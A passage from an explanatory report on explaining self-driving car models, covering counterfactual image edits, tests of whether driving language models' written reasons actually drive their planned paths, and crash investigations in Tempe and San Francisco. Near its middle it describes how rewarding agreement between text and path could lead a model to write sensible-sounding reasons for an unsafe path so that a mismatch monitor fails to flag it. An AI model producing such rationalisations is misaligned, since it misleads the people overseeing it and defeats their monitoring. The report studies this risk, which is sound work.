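| Mentioned the left side | 65% | 0% |

This is good evidence that counterfactuals can help people predict a model's output and notice a fault, which are two parts of informed oversight. One participant guessed at a cause of the fault, asking whether the training images had been mirrored without changing the labels.

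The size of the benefit probably won't carry over to ordinary models. Zemni and colleagues arranged for the model to be wrong on half the images in each set so that participants couldn't rely on knowing how to drive, which helps explain why the control group did little better than chance. People can often predict a mostly accurate model by working out the right answer themselves, which leaves less for an explanation to add. The control group also saw no explanation, so the experiment doesn't show that counterfactuals work better than heatmaps. The planted fault also concerned the position of cars, which OCTET is good at changing.

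The 65% is also slightly too high, because it includes everyone who used the word "left", even one person who named a different problem when asked to identify one. A third of the group saw the counterfactuals and never mentioned the left side.

### What the generator cannot draw

A generator trained on ordinary traffic may be unable to draw an overturned lorry. If the driving model mishandles overturned lorries, the search will then miss the fault, and a developer may wrongly conclude that the model handles them safely. Rebuilt images can also lose small details. Zemni and colleagues found that those produced by STEEX sometimes lacked lane lines or brake lights.

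Rebuilding a photograph can change the model's decision before the search edits anything. This happened to about 9% of images in OCTET. Someone comparing the photograph with the counterfactual would then wrongly attribute the change to the visible edit. Comparing the counterfactual with the rebuilt image avoids this mistake, if the developer also checks the model's output on the rebuilt image.

Choosing what to edit is another difficulty. In *SAFE* (2023), Samadi, Shirian and colleagues object that generative methods often work with features the user selects instead of those the model relies on. They use a saliency map to guide the edits, so the result depends on how faithful the map is. A newer method, in *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models*, also edits individual objects but draws them with a diffusion model, the type of generator many current image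 tools use. Better pictures would reduce the losses from rebuilding the scene, but several different edits could still flip the same decision.

*GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) addresses that ambiguity by collecting many counterfactuals. In the paper's example, turning a red metal ball brown flips a classifier's output. The classifier might be detecting red things, red metal things or the absence of brown things. One model describes in words how the images in each pair differ, and a language model looks for patterns in the descriptions and proposes general explanations. An image editor then adds or removes each proposed feature in other images to measure its effect on the output. This intervention test is needed because the language models may have produced false descriptions or explanations.

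For a classifier that predicts whether the car can turn right, the proposals included dense traffic in the left lane, a wet road and a bright dashboard. In the talk *Explaining vision-based driving models*, Zablocki (2025) reported a causal effect of 47% for dense traffic in the left lane, where 100% would mean that it fully controlled the decision. Several other proposals did not correlate with the decision at all. Zablocki also reported 100% bias detection with GIFT, compared with 65% in the OCTET study. The comparison is not quite fair, because GIFT describes the fault in words, while OCTET's participants had to work it out from pictures.

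### From a decision to a trajectory

Current driving models output a trajectory, and "stop" or "go" is a very coarse summary of one. An edit to a scene either changes a classifier's label or doesn't, but almost any edit shifts a planned path a little, so somebody has to decide how large a shift matters. OCTET can handle outputs richer than a label. Zemni and colleagues applied it to a network that marks the driveable parts of the road. They drew the output they wanted and searched for a scene that would produce it. The results confirmed that the network treats a lane behind a broken white line as driveable, but not one behind a double yellow line.

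If a planner reads a written description of the traffic, the search can edit the text and needs no image generator. *DRIV-EX* (Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) did this with a highway planner built on the language model Llama 3 8B, and found that the planner had learned to base lane changes on the car's own sideways speed, at the expense of safety. Sideways speed resembles the dashboard brake light in de Haan and colleagues' example, because a car that is moving sideways has usually already begun to change lanes.

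For camera-based models, Panda and colleagues used a fixed edit instead of searching for one. They painted out objects one at a time in 210 scenes and measured how far the path planned by the driving model Alpamayo 1 moved on average. Removing a red traffic light shifted the path by 0.76 metres and removing a green one by 0.23 metres, which is reassuring. The results for single scenes are less reassuring. In one, the most influential object was a tennis racket. When they repeated the runs with different random seeds, only about 40% of the three most influential objects in a scene stayed in the top three. The averages may therefore be useful to a developer, but an investigator couldn't rely on one scene's ranking to explain a crash. Some of the instability may come from the set-up, which gave the model a single still image and blanked out every camera except the front one.

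Removing objects also has the weakness that Kim and Canny's masking test had with paired lane markings. If two objects would each make the car stop, removing just one doesn't change the decision. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) therefore starts from an empty road and adds one object at a time, which shows that each forces a stop. It passes the objects' simulated positions and other data straight to the planner, so it doesn't need to generate an image. However, this method can miss objects that matter only in combination. A parked van may hardly alter the plan on an otherwise empty road but force a stop when an oncoming car leaves no room to pass it.

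## Driving models that state their reasons in words

The driving models that Prasad and colleagues steered and that Panda and colleagues tested also write a sentence about what the car is about to do. A sentence such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead" is far easier to read than a heatmap or a pair of edited street scenes. It is a correct explanation only if the car slows down and the light is the reason.

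### From text to trajectory

Vision-language-action models for driving, or driving VLAs, extend language models that also accept images. Such a model usually produces its output piece by piece, and each piece can depend on everything before it. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), in which the chip maker NVIDIA describes its model of that name, gives the order: camera images and the car's recent motion, then the reasoning, then the trajectory. In symbols,

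$$p(c,a\mid x)=p(c\mid x)\;p(a\mid c,x)$$

where $x$ stands for the images and other inputs, $c$ for the text and $a$ for the trajectory. The last factor lets the trajectory depend on the text, but it contains the images too. A network that has learned to plan from the images alone could write almost anything without changing its path.

The models differ in how they connect the text to the car's planned path. AutoVLA writes several steps of reasoning, then adds symbols for small movements of the car to the same sequence. The Alpamayo models write one sentence that links a decision to its cause, and a separate network converts the language model's internal state into a trajectory. ORION answers a series of questions about the scene, but its planner receives a list of numbers from inside the language model instead of the written answers.

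NVIDIA gives several reasons for having the text. People can read it, software could check it against the planned path during the drive, and it provides something extra to reward in training. Alpamayo-R1 also planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases than a version that only outputs trajectories. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) likewise lists interpretability among the clear advantages of these systems. But text can improve driving without describing how the model chose its path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a later survey, warns that some designs produce text and trajectory from the same visual features without making the trajectory depend on the text, which may then be a rationalisation after the fact. (Language models that write reasons for a medical diagnosis raise the same doubt.)

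### Editing the text and blanking the cameras

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues tested four such models at KAIST, a South Korean university. They let each model write its text and plan a path, then fed an edited text back in with the same images and random seed. They measured the average distance between matching points on the original and new paths.

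A path can shift merely because the wording is different. To allow for this, Manalu and colleagues also fed in a harmless paraphrase and subtracted its effect:

$$\Delta_T=D(a_T,a_{\text{self}})-D(a_{\text{para}},a_{\text{self}})$$

Here $D$ is the distance between two paths, $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path planned with the model's own text, $a_T$ is the path planned with the edited text, and $a_{\text{para}}$ is the path planned with the paraphrase. If an edit moves the path by 0.9 metres and the paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the effect attributed to the edit is 0.6 metres.

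Some edits changed the decision. For instance, a language model rewrote "nudge left" as "nudge right", or the researchers pasted in the decision from another scene. Other edits deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length. For comparison, the researchers also blanked the cameras and measured how far the path moved. The table gives the average shifts in metres.

| Model | Text deleted | Filler | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
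|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

(ORION's figures come from a different set of scenes from the others.)

For ORION and AutoVLA, having some text mattered more than what it meant. Reversing the decision stated in ORION's text had no more effect than rephrasing it. Even the effect of deleting the text is hard to interpret, because the gap it leaves is unlike anything in the training data, as with the grey square on the X-ray.

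Alpamayo-1.5 behaved in the opposite way. Deleting its text moved the path hardly more than paraphrasing it did, but rewriting the decision moved the path by 0.64 metres. That is about 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras, and the largest effect of changed meaning that Manalu and colleagues found in any model. Perhaps the model's own text usually repeats what the images already imply, so removing it changes little, while text that conflicts with the images shifts the path partly towards what the text says. Alpamayo-R1 reacted to rewritten decisions but hardly at all to decisions from other scenes. According to Manalu and colleagues, the only difference between the two Alpamayo models is that version 1.5 also went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out many outputs and training favours those that score well. That extra training may have strengthened the link between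 text and path.

The 19% doesn't measure the text's share of responsibility for the driving, because blanking the cameras removes the road, the traffic and the lane markings, and even a car that followed its text perfectly would need the images to stay in its lane. Changing "keep speed" to "slow down" might also require a shift of only a few metres, even if the car followed the new text completely. A comparison with the path of a car that carried out the edited decision would be more informative.

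### Removing the object that the text names

Manalu and colleagues then edited the images instead of the text. They took scenes in which a model's text named one removable object, such as a stopped truck, as the reason for its decision. Software painted out the object, its shadow and its reflections in every camera view and frame, and people checked the results. The model then wrote a new text and planned a new path. This gave 157 cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

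The new texts no longer mentioned the missing object as present or relevant, which is encouraging because it means the text responds to the images. But the path did not always follow the text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same.

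A second object with the same effect might explain a mismatch in Panda and colleagues' tests, but not here, because the new text itself called for a different manoeuvre. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often such mismatches occurred, so their test shows only that they happen.

### Left, right and the shape of the road

They also checked unedited outputs, comparing each stated move to the left or right with the side on which the planned path ended. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes (93%), and in 66 of 74 on a second set of scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in 71 of 155 (46%) and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121 (49%), no better than chance. For Alpamayo-1.5, the typical endpoint after "left" was one centimetre from the typical endpoint after "right".

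Bends in the road could produce much of this. An Alpamayo trajectory covers 6.4 seconds, in which a car going 50 kilometres an hour travels about 89 metres. On a gentle bend with a radius of 500 metres, keeping to its lane moves the car about 8 metres to one side, while nudging past a parked car might move it one metre. If the model writes "nudge left" on a road that bends right, the path will therefore end on the right even if the car does what the text describes. Since roads bend both ways, this would push the score towards 50% and bring the typical left and right endpoints together, which is what happened to both Alpamayo models. Manalu and colleagues describe no correction for it. The problem would affect AutoVLA less if its texts mostly described full turns at junctions, as the 7 metres between its typical left and right endpoints suggest.

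In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) point out that a curve can look like a lane change in raw coordinates. They hand-labelled 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo-1.5. Of the 100 texts that were correct about the scene, safe and logical, 74 came with a path that carried out the stated manoeuvre. This sample also includes decisions about speed, so 74% isn't directly comparable with 46%, but the 46% figure probably understates how often the model's path matches its text.

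In 43 of the other 50 texts, the stated reason didn't fit the scene, as when the model kept its distance from a vehicle "directly ahead" that was in the next lane. Only 16 of 42 texts about lane changes were reliable, compared with 61 of 75 about staying in the lane.

A model's text is consistent with its path if the path does what the text describes, but it is faithful only if it also reflects what produced the path. AutoVLA's path nearly always matched the stated direction, yet pasting in a decision from another scene barely changed the path. This can happen because AutoVLA receives a driving instruction along with its images. An instruction to turn left can produce both a sentence about turning left and a left turn, without either affecting the other. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched the stated direction much less often, but it depended more on what the text meant.

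### Questions about what matters in a scene

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, tested whether models can tell which objects affect the car. Their benchmark sorts everything visible into three groups:

- An active object is one whose absence over the last two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. A green light that the car is driving through is active.
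- A dormant object has no effect now but could gain one within half a second through a single physically possible change, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.
- A distractor, such as a car parked well out of the way, is visible but neither active nor dormant.

These labels yielded 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. A language model drafted the labels and people reviewed every scene, correcting 46% of them. In a later check of 365 questions, three had wrong answers.

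Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model with no specific training to plan paths, did best of the 13 models, with 70.6% of its answers correct. Guessing would score 45.8%. ImpromptuVLA, the best driving model, reached 69.3%. Four driving models did worse than chance, including Alpamayo-1.5 at 36.9%. Chembu and colleagues found that some models favour one answer whatever the question, and they counted any answer their software could not read as wrong, so the low scores partly reflect trouble with the format, not only ignorance. ORION answered 57% of the questions correctly, but its reasons had so little substance that two language models acting as judges gave them an average of 0.19 out of 2.

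Across the 13 models, the share of correct answers was almost unrelated to the error of the planned path, with a correlation of about −0.1. With so few models this is a rough estimate, and a true correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5 would fit the data. The correlation also compares models with each other, so it can't show whether any one model's path depends on its text.

A more direct test gave the models a changed premise, such as a red light, and asked for a new path. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases. WiseAD did best, changing its path clearly and in the right direction in 48.7%. Chembu and colleagues scored the new paths against 1,000 reference paths, which they had to construct because nobody can record what a driver would have done in a scene that never happened. A language model with planning tools proposed the reference paths, and automatic checks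 removed any that hit something or left the permitted lanes. These checks show that a path is possible, but not that a good driver would choose it. Each question has only one reference path, so a safe stop that comes earlier than the reference counts as an error. The cameras still show the original scene, so a planner that follows a visible green light rather than a sentence about a red one is not obviously at fault.

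Chembu and colleagues also replaced Alpamayo-1.5's text in a single scene with five conflicting texts, including an order to brake at once, and the path didn't change. This seems to contradict the KAIST result, but one scene is weak evidence against an average over hundreds. *VLADriveBench* (2026) edited the same model's texts in a driving simulator and, according to Yu and colleagues' summary, found that they influence the car's actions, while ORION's texts do not. These tests suggest that Alpamayo-1.5's text has some influence on its path, but not in every scene.

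### Rewarding agreement between text and path

Developers have responded by training models to keep text and path consistent. NVIDIA added a reward for this to Alpamayo-R1's reinforcement learning and reports 37% better consistency. *WorkDrive* (2026), a paper on driving through roadworks, compares the stated manoeuvre with the average curvature of the path and rewards agreement. Agreement rose from 80.2% to 100%, but a high score was to be expected because the reward and the score measure the same thing. Curvature also depends on the bends in the road, so the measure may share the weakness of the left-right test.

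A model rewarded for agreement between its stated reasons and its planned path can earn that reward in two ways. It can change the path to fit the text, which would make the text more informative about what determines the car's path. It can also change the text to fit a path it has already chosen, in which case the text describes the path more accurately but still doesn't explain why the model chose it.

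Foutter, Cercola and colleagues at Stanford and NVIDIA (2026) formalize this argument in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* They call a model strictly faithful if changing any step of its reasoning changes everything that follows from it. If someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", the model must plan a right turn, even when the images clearly call for going straight. They show that faithfulness guarantees consistency, but not the reverse.

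Since strict faithfulness is hard to train for directly, they reward a more thorough kind of consistency:

$$F=R(o,z_1)\,R(z_1,z_2)\,R(z_2,z_3)\,R(z_3,a)\,R(z_2,a)$$

The images are $o$, the scene description $z_1$, the justification $z_2$, the decision $z_3$ and the path $a$. Each $R$ is 1 if its two parts fit together and 0 if they don't, so a single mismatch makes the whole score zero. If the scene description mentioned a cyclist who wasn't in the images, the first $R$ would be 0 even if the car braked as announced. In practice, a smaller model called Pinocchio estimates each $R$, and training rewards high estimates.

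On driving data from Germany, all the links held for 61.4% of the outputs. The figure was 57.5% for a model whose reward came from comparing its reasoning with an expert's, and 43.4% for one trained only on the accuracy of its path. The average path error rose slightly, from 4.17 metres for the accuracy-only model to 4.32. One reason for caution is that Google's Gemini model supplied the labels that trained Pinocchio and also did the final scoring, so any blind spot of Gemini's would affect both. (Four people checked 100 examples, and Gemini mostly agreed with the majority.)

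Foutter and colleagues also painted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model recognised the hazard and responded accordingly in about five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo-1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only about two scenes, and both models failed in more than 90% of the scenes.

Rewarding agreement may also weaken a model's reasoning. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 33.7 percentage points lower on CausalDriveBench than Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model from the same family as the one it builds on. OpenREAD, whose training rewarded correct answers separately from the path, scored only 2.3 points lower than its own base model. Chembu and colleagues suggest that the consistency reward ties a model's reasoning to ordinary driving and penalises correct reasoning about unusual situations. They compared only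 three reward designs and retrained none of the models, so this remains a guess.

### Binding the path to a stated decision

Other developers changed the model's design. *dVLM-AD* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that fills in a template of text and path together, refining both over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. On driving data from Waymo, the path matched the stated behaviour 80.1% of the time, compared with 72.8% for a left-to-right model with the same driving training. On a second dataset the gap was smaller, 87.8% against 85.5%. The two models started from different language models, which may account for part of the difference. Because the text can change to match the path during refinement, better agreement is only weak evidence of whether the text determines the path or the path determines the text.

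*Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) makes the planned path depend on the language model's decision. The model must choose between stopping, slowing down, keeping its speed and accelerating, and give a target, such as the speed to reach. The planner receives this choice as a code that carries nothing else from the language model. A fixed rule can then identify the decision from any planned path. For example, a path counts as "stop" if its final speed is below half a metre per second.

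If every training scene came with one correct path, a planner could still learn that path from the images alone, without using the code. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave each scene several paths, one for every decision that would be safe and legal there, so that the planner needs the decision to determine which path to produce. When they left out the extra paths, mismatches between decision and plan rose from 2% to 25%.

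In simulated driving on ten routes, the full model's plan contradicted its stated decision in 1.8% of frames, compared with 83.5% for MindDrive, an earlier model with a similar structure. Zhang and colleagues also forced the decision to a different value and checked whether the plan changed to match. It did in at least 99% of frames, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. Because this test intervenes on the decision, it is evidence of faithfulness and not just of consistency.

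That evidence covers the decision but not the reason for it. If the model writes that it will slow down for a pedestrian, its plan will almost certainly slow the car, but the pedestrian may not be what led to the decision. Removing the pedestrian from the images, as Manalu and colleagues did with trucks, would help test this. The design also covers only speed, so a stated lane change does not constrain the plan. The car's actual motion still differed from the stated decision in 52.4% of frames, so a passenger reading the decisions would often see the car do something else. This happens because the model keeps replanning and may replace a plan before the car has carried it out.

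The design does give people a way to intervene. The planner accepts a decision from any source, so a developer can add a rule, such as stopping at red lights, without retraining anything. When Zhang and colleagues added rules for traffic lights and collisions, the planner needed no changes, but the overall driving score on the ten routes fell slightly, from 53.1 to 51.6.

Checking whether a model's text matches its planned path can help with oversight even where nobody has established that the text is faithful. Among the 100 reliable texts that Yu and colleagues examined, 7 of the 26 paths that contradicted their text were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. A monitor in the car could treat a mismatch as a warning. The monitor Yu and colleagues tested flagged most of the unsafe cases once it measured the path relative to the lane, but it also raised many false alarms. People had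 also removed the unreliable texts by hand beforehand, which nobody can do while the car is moving. Rewarding a model when its text and path agree could make such a monitor less useful. If the model learns to write a sensible-sounding reason for whatever path it has planned, its text will match even an unsafe path, and the monitor won't flag it.

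## Two self-driving car crashes and the records that explained them

After a crash, investigators want to know what the car detected, what its software predicted and why it didn't stop. In two crashes, one in Tempe, Arizona, and one in San Francisco, they could answer most of this from the cars' logs, without attention maps or counterfactual explanations. The software in both cars detected objects, classified them, predicted their paths and then planned what the car should do. The logs kept the output of each stage, so investigators could see where errors had occurred.

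### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

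| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between the two paths above | Continued |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving | Continued |
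| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detected an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator took the wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It did not predict by default that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's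 movement, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

Uber had also restricted emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 0.7 g, the software waited one second for the alarm to clear or the operator to take over. It didn't alert the operator when the wait began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the car didn't brake hard to reduce the impact.

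Video from inside the car showed that the operator looked down six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its log contained no such activity. Records from a streaming service showed her account was playing a television show throughout the trip.

The video of the road was less reliable. It shows the woman emerging from the darkness only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. Four nights after the crash, police drove the same car towards an officer dressed like the victim and holding a bicycle. The driver could see the officer from 194 metres away.

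### What could have prevented the death in Tempe

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from where it hit the woman, and from there she would have been in a driver's normal field of view. The NTSB calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time.

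The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might also have prevented the crash. Uber had set it to switch off during automated driving, partly because the radars in Volvo's and Uber's systems could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk across the road, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo was assessing its own product. But in a track test by the British firm Thatcham Research, the standard Volvo also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down significantly.

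Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's history when its classification changed and allowed for people crossing the road anywhere. In the simulation, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber's engineers had revised the software after studying this crash, so the result is better evidence that they fixed this failure than that they fixed similar ones.

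A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the one-second wait alone would have achieved little. When the wait began, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact. Full braking could have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had acted at once, but Uber's software also limited how quickly the braking could build up. With that limit in place, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39.

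The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety practices among the contributing factors. Yet any one of several changes would probably have saved the woman's life. Counterfactuals can identify those changes, but choosing one as the main cause also requires a judgement about what each party should have done.

### San Francisco, October 2023

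On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath it.

Cruise (2024) published two reports it had commissioned, one by the engineering firm Exponent on the crash and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on what Cruise had told regulators. Exponent's engineers went frame by frame through the taxi's data, including its camera video, object tracks, predicted paths, planned movements and wheel speeds.

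| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian. The taxi, at 17.6 mph, predicts that neither will enter its path |
| −0.78 | The pedestrian lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software detects that something is in the way, and starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
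| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 metres |

The software used the object's last tracked position to work out which side of the taxi had made contact. Just before impact, the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only the woman's raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side collision the taxi was supposed to pull over in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but a mislabelled lane edge on its map made the software treat its position as an unacceptable place to stop.

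Exponent calls the side-collision error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor, but by its account, correcting either one would probably have kept the taxi in place.

The analysis also rules out misclassification as the reason the taxi drove on. The software kept losing its classification of the woman as a pedestrian, but after a collision it treated everything other than a vehicle as it would treat a pedestrian, so a correct classification wouldn't have changed its response.

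Exponent then asked whether a human driver would have hit her. It allowed two to three seconds for a driver to react to an unexpected hazard at night and just over one second to brake. Because the two impacts were only 2.9 seconds apart, it concluded that a reasonable driver would probably not have avoided her.

Exponent's stopping calculation weakens this conclusion. The taxi could have avoided her completely if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before the moment of impact. A driver who took two seconds to react to the Nissan hitting her would have started braking 0.9 seconds before that moment, which might have been just enough. Software that responded to the same event could have had more time. Exponent nevertheless says that the collision might have been unavoidable even then, which is hard to reconcile with its 0.78-second figure. It does list as a contributing factor the software's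 failure to anticipate that she might end up in the taxi's lane. What happened after the collision is easier to judge, because an alert driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

Comparisons between a self-driving car and a human driver depend on which conditions are kept the same. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the child came out from behind a tall SUV and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* quotes the company's estimate that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

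If "the same situation" includes a speed of 17 mph, the estimate doesn't consider whether a careful driver would already have been going slower. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation. It noted that the crash happened at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby (NHTSA, 2026). The NTSB is also investigating and has not yet determined a cause.

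### Changing the event or changing the input

All of these are counterfactuals about an event. They concern whether the harm would still have occurred if something about the people, the car or its software had been different. To assess them, investigators need to know how cars brake and how people react.

A counterfactual explanation changes the model's input instead. For the Tempe crash, a developer might remove the bicycle from the sensor data and check whether the classifier returned "pedestrian". If it did, the developer would know what had caused the misclassification, but not whether the woman would have lived, because her survival also depended on the predicted path, the braking rules and the operator.

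The Tempe timeline records each change of classification but not the reason for it. A saliency map of the sensor data might also have suggested a reason, such as the bicycle's frame, which developers could then have checked with an intervention test.

A heatmap could have been misleading about the crash as a whole. It might have highlighted the woman clearly from 5.6 seconds before impact, which would have looked reassuring, even though the software kept discarding her past positions. A heatmap of the sensor data also would not have shown Uber's braking rules or the mislabelled lane edge on Cruise's map.

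### When one network does everything

Many recent driving models use a single network to turn camera images into a trajectory. After a crash, the log might contain the images, the trajectory and perhaps a sentence of text, but no entry showing that the system reclassified an object from "vehicle" to "bicycle". If the car braked too late, the trajectory could look the same whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian, misjudged where she was going, or responded too weakly to a danger it had detected.

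Investigators could still experiment if the manufacturer had kept the exact network and sensor data and the law gave them access. They could rerun the last few seconds with the pedestrian edited out, or with her walking in a different direction, and see how the trajectory changed. But such results can change with the random seed, as they did in Panda and colleagues' tests, so investigators would need many runs and might still not get a clear answer.

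Developers could also train the network to output object classifications and predicted paths alongside its trajectory. This would produce something like the Tempe timeline but, as with written reasons, the classifications would explain the trajectory only if the trajectory depended on them. Repairs would also be harder to isolate, because retraining a network can change how it drives in unrelated situations, whereas Uber could change its rule about discarding an object's history and leave other rules alone.

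Simple records are enough to answer some questions. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, killing a 76-year-old woman. Condon (2026) reports in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* that the driver told police Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), was on. Investigators used data recovered from the car to establish that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed.

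The pedal reading was informative because the main question was who had been controlling the car. If the software had steered into the house on its own, the same data would have shown what the car did but not why. Tesla also had the data first. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), its head of AI posted the pedal position and speed on social media three days after the crash, about three weeks before the NTSB published its findings.

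### What Cruise told regulators

In San Francisco, Cruise had good records within hours but gave regulators an incomplete account. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer told colleagues that the taxi appeared to have moved on with the pedestrian underneath. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, knew this before that day's meetings with officials. Cruise also had a 45-second video that showed the dragging.

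Cruise's staff planned to play the video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. NHTSA received the full video that afternoon, but Cruise's first two written reports to the agency left out the dragging. Cruise also kept telling journalists that the taxi had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian, even though senior communications staff knew otherwise.

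California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October. The chief executive resigned and nine other executives lost their jobs, Axios reported in *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but none of the regulators. Cruise already knew that its taxi had dragged the woman but failed to tell the officials, so a more faithful explanation of the software would not have solved the problem. The published version of Exponent's analysis blacks out much of the description of how the collision software worked, so outsiders cannot fully check why the software recorded a side impact.

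## Explanations given to passengers, safety drivers and remote operators

An explanation is only useful to passengers, drivers and remote operators if they can act on it. They might be able to prevent a crash, but they have much less time than investigators, who can spend months on a crash's records. A passenger in a driverless taxi can at most ask it to stop. In July 2026 US regulators cleared some robotaxis to operate without steering wheels, and brake pedals may eventually go too, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). A driver who supervises the automation may have to take over within seconds. A remote operator advises the car from an office, usually after it has stopped.

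### A car that announced its braking

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) reports an early experiment with 64 students in a driving simulator. The students steered, and the car braked by itself when something appeared in its path. About a second before it braked, a recorded voice gave one group the action ("Car is braking"), another the reason ("Obstacle ahead") and a third both. A fourth group heard nothing.

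Students who heard both messages felt the most anxious, annoyed and frustrated, but they ran over the edge of the road least often, 1.06 times on average, compared with 2.81 for those who heard only the action. Hearing only the reason led to better driving than hearing only the action, but made no difference compared with silence. The claim in the paper's abstract that the reason improved driving is therefore true only of the first comparison.

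Even the difference in road-edge excursions may be due to chance. It was the only significant result among six driving measures, which included collisions. Testing six measures makes a false positive more likely, and the usual correction would require a p-value below about 0.008, but the statistic Koo and colleagues report corresponds to about 0.011. The experiment also tested how messages affected the students' own steering, not whether they could notice a mistake by the automation.

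### What a two-second explanation costs

At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, so a driver who listens to a two-second explanation before doing anything has used up 28 metres. Taking over and braking use up more:

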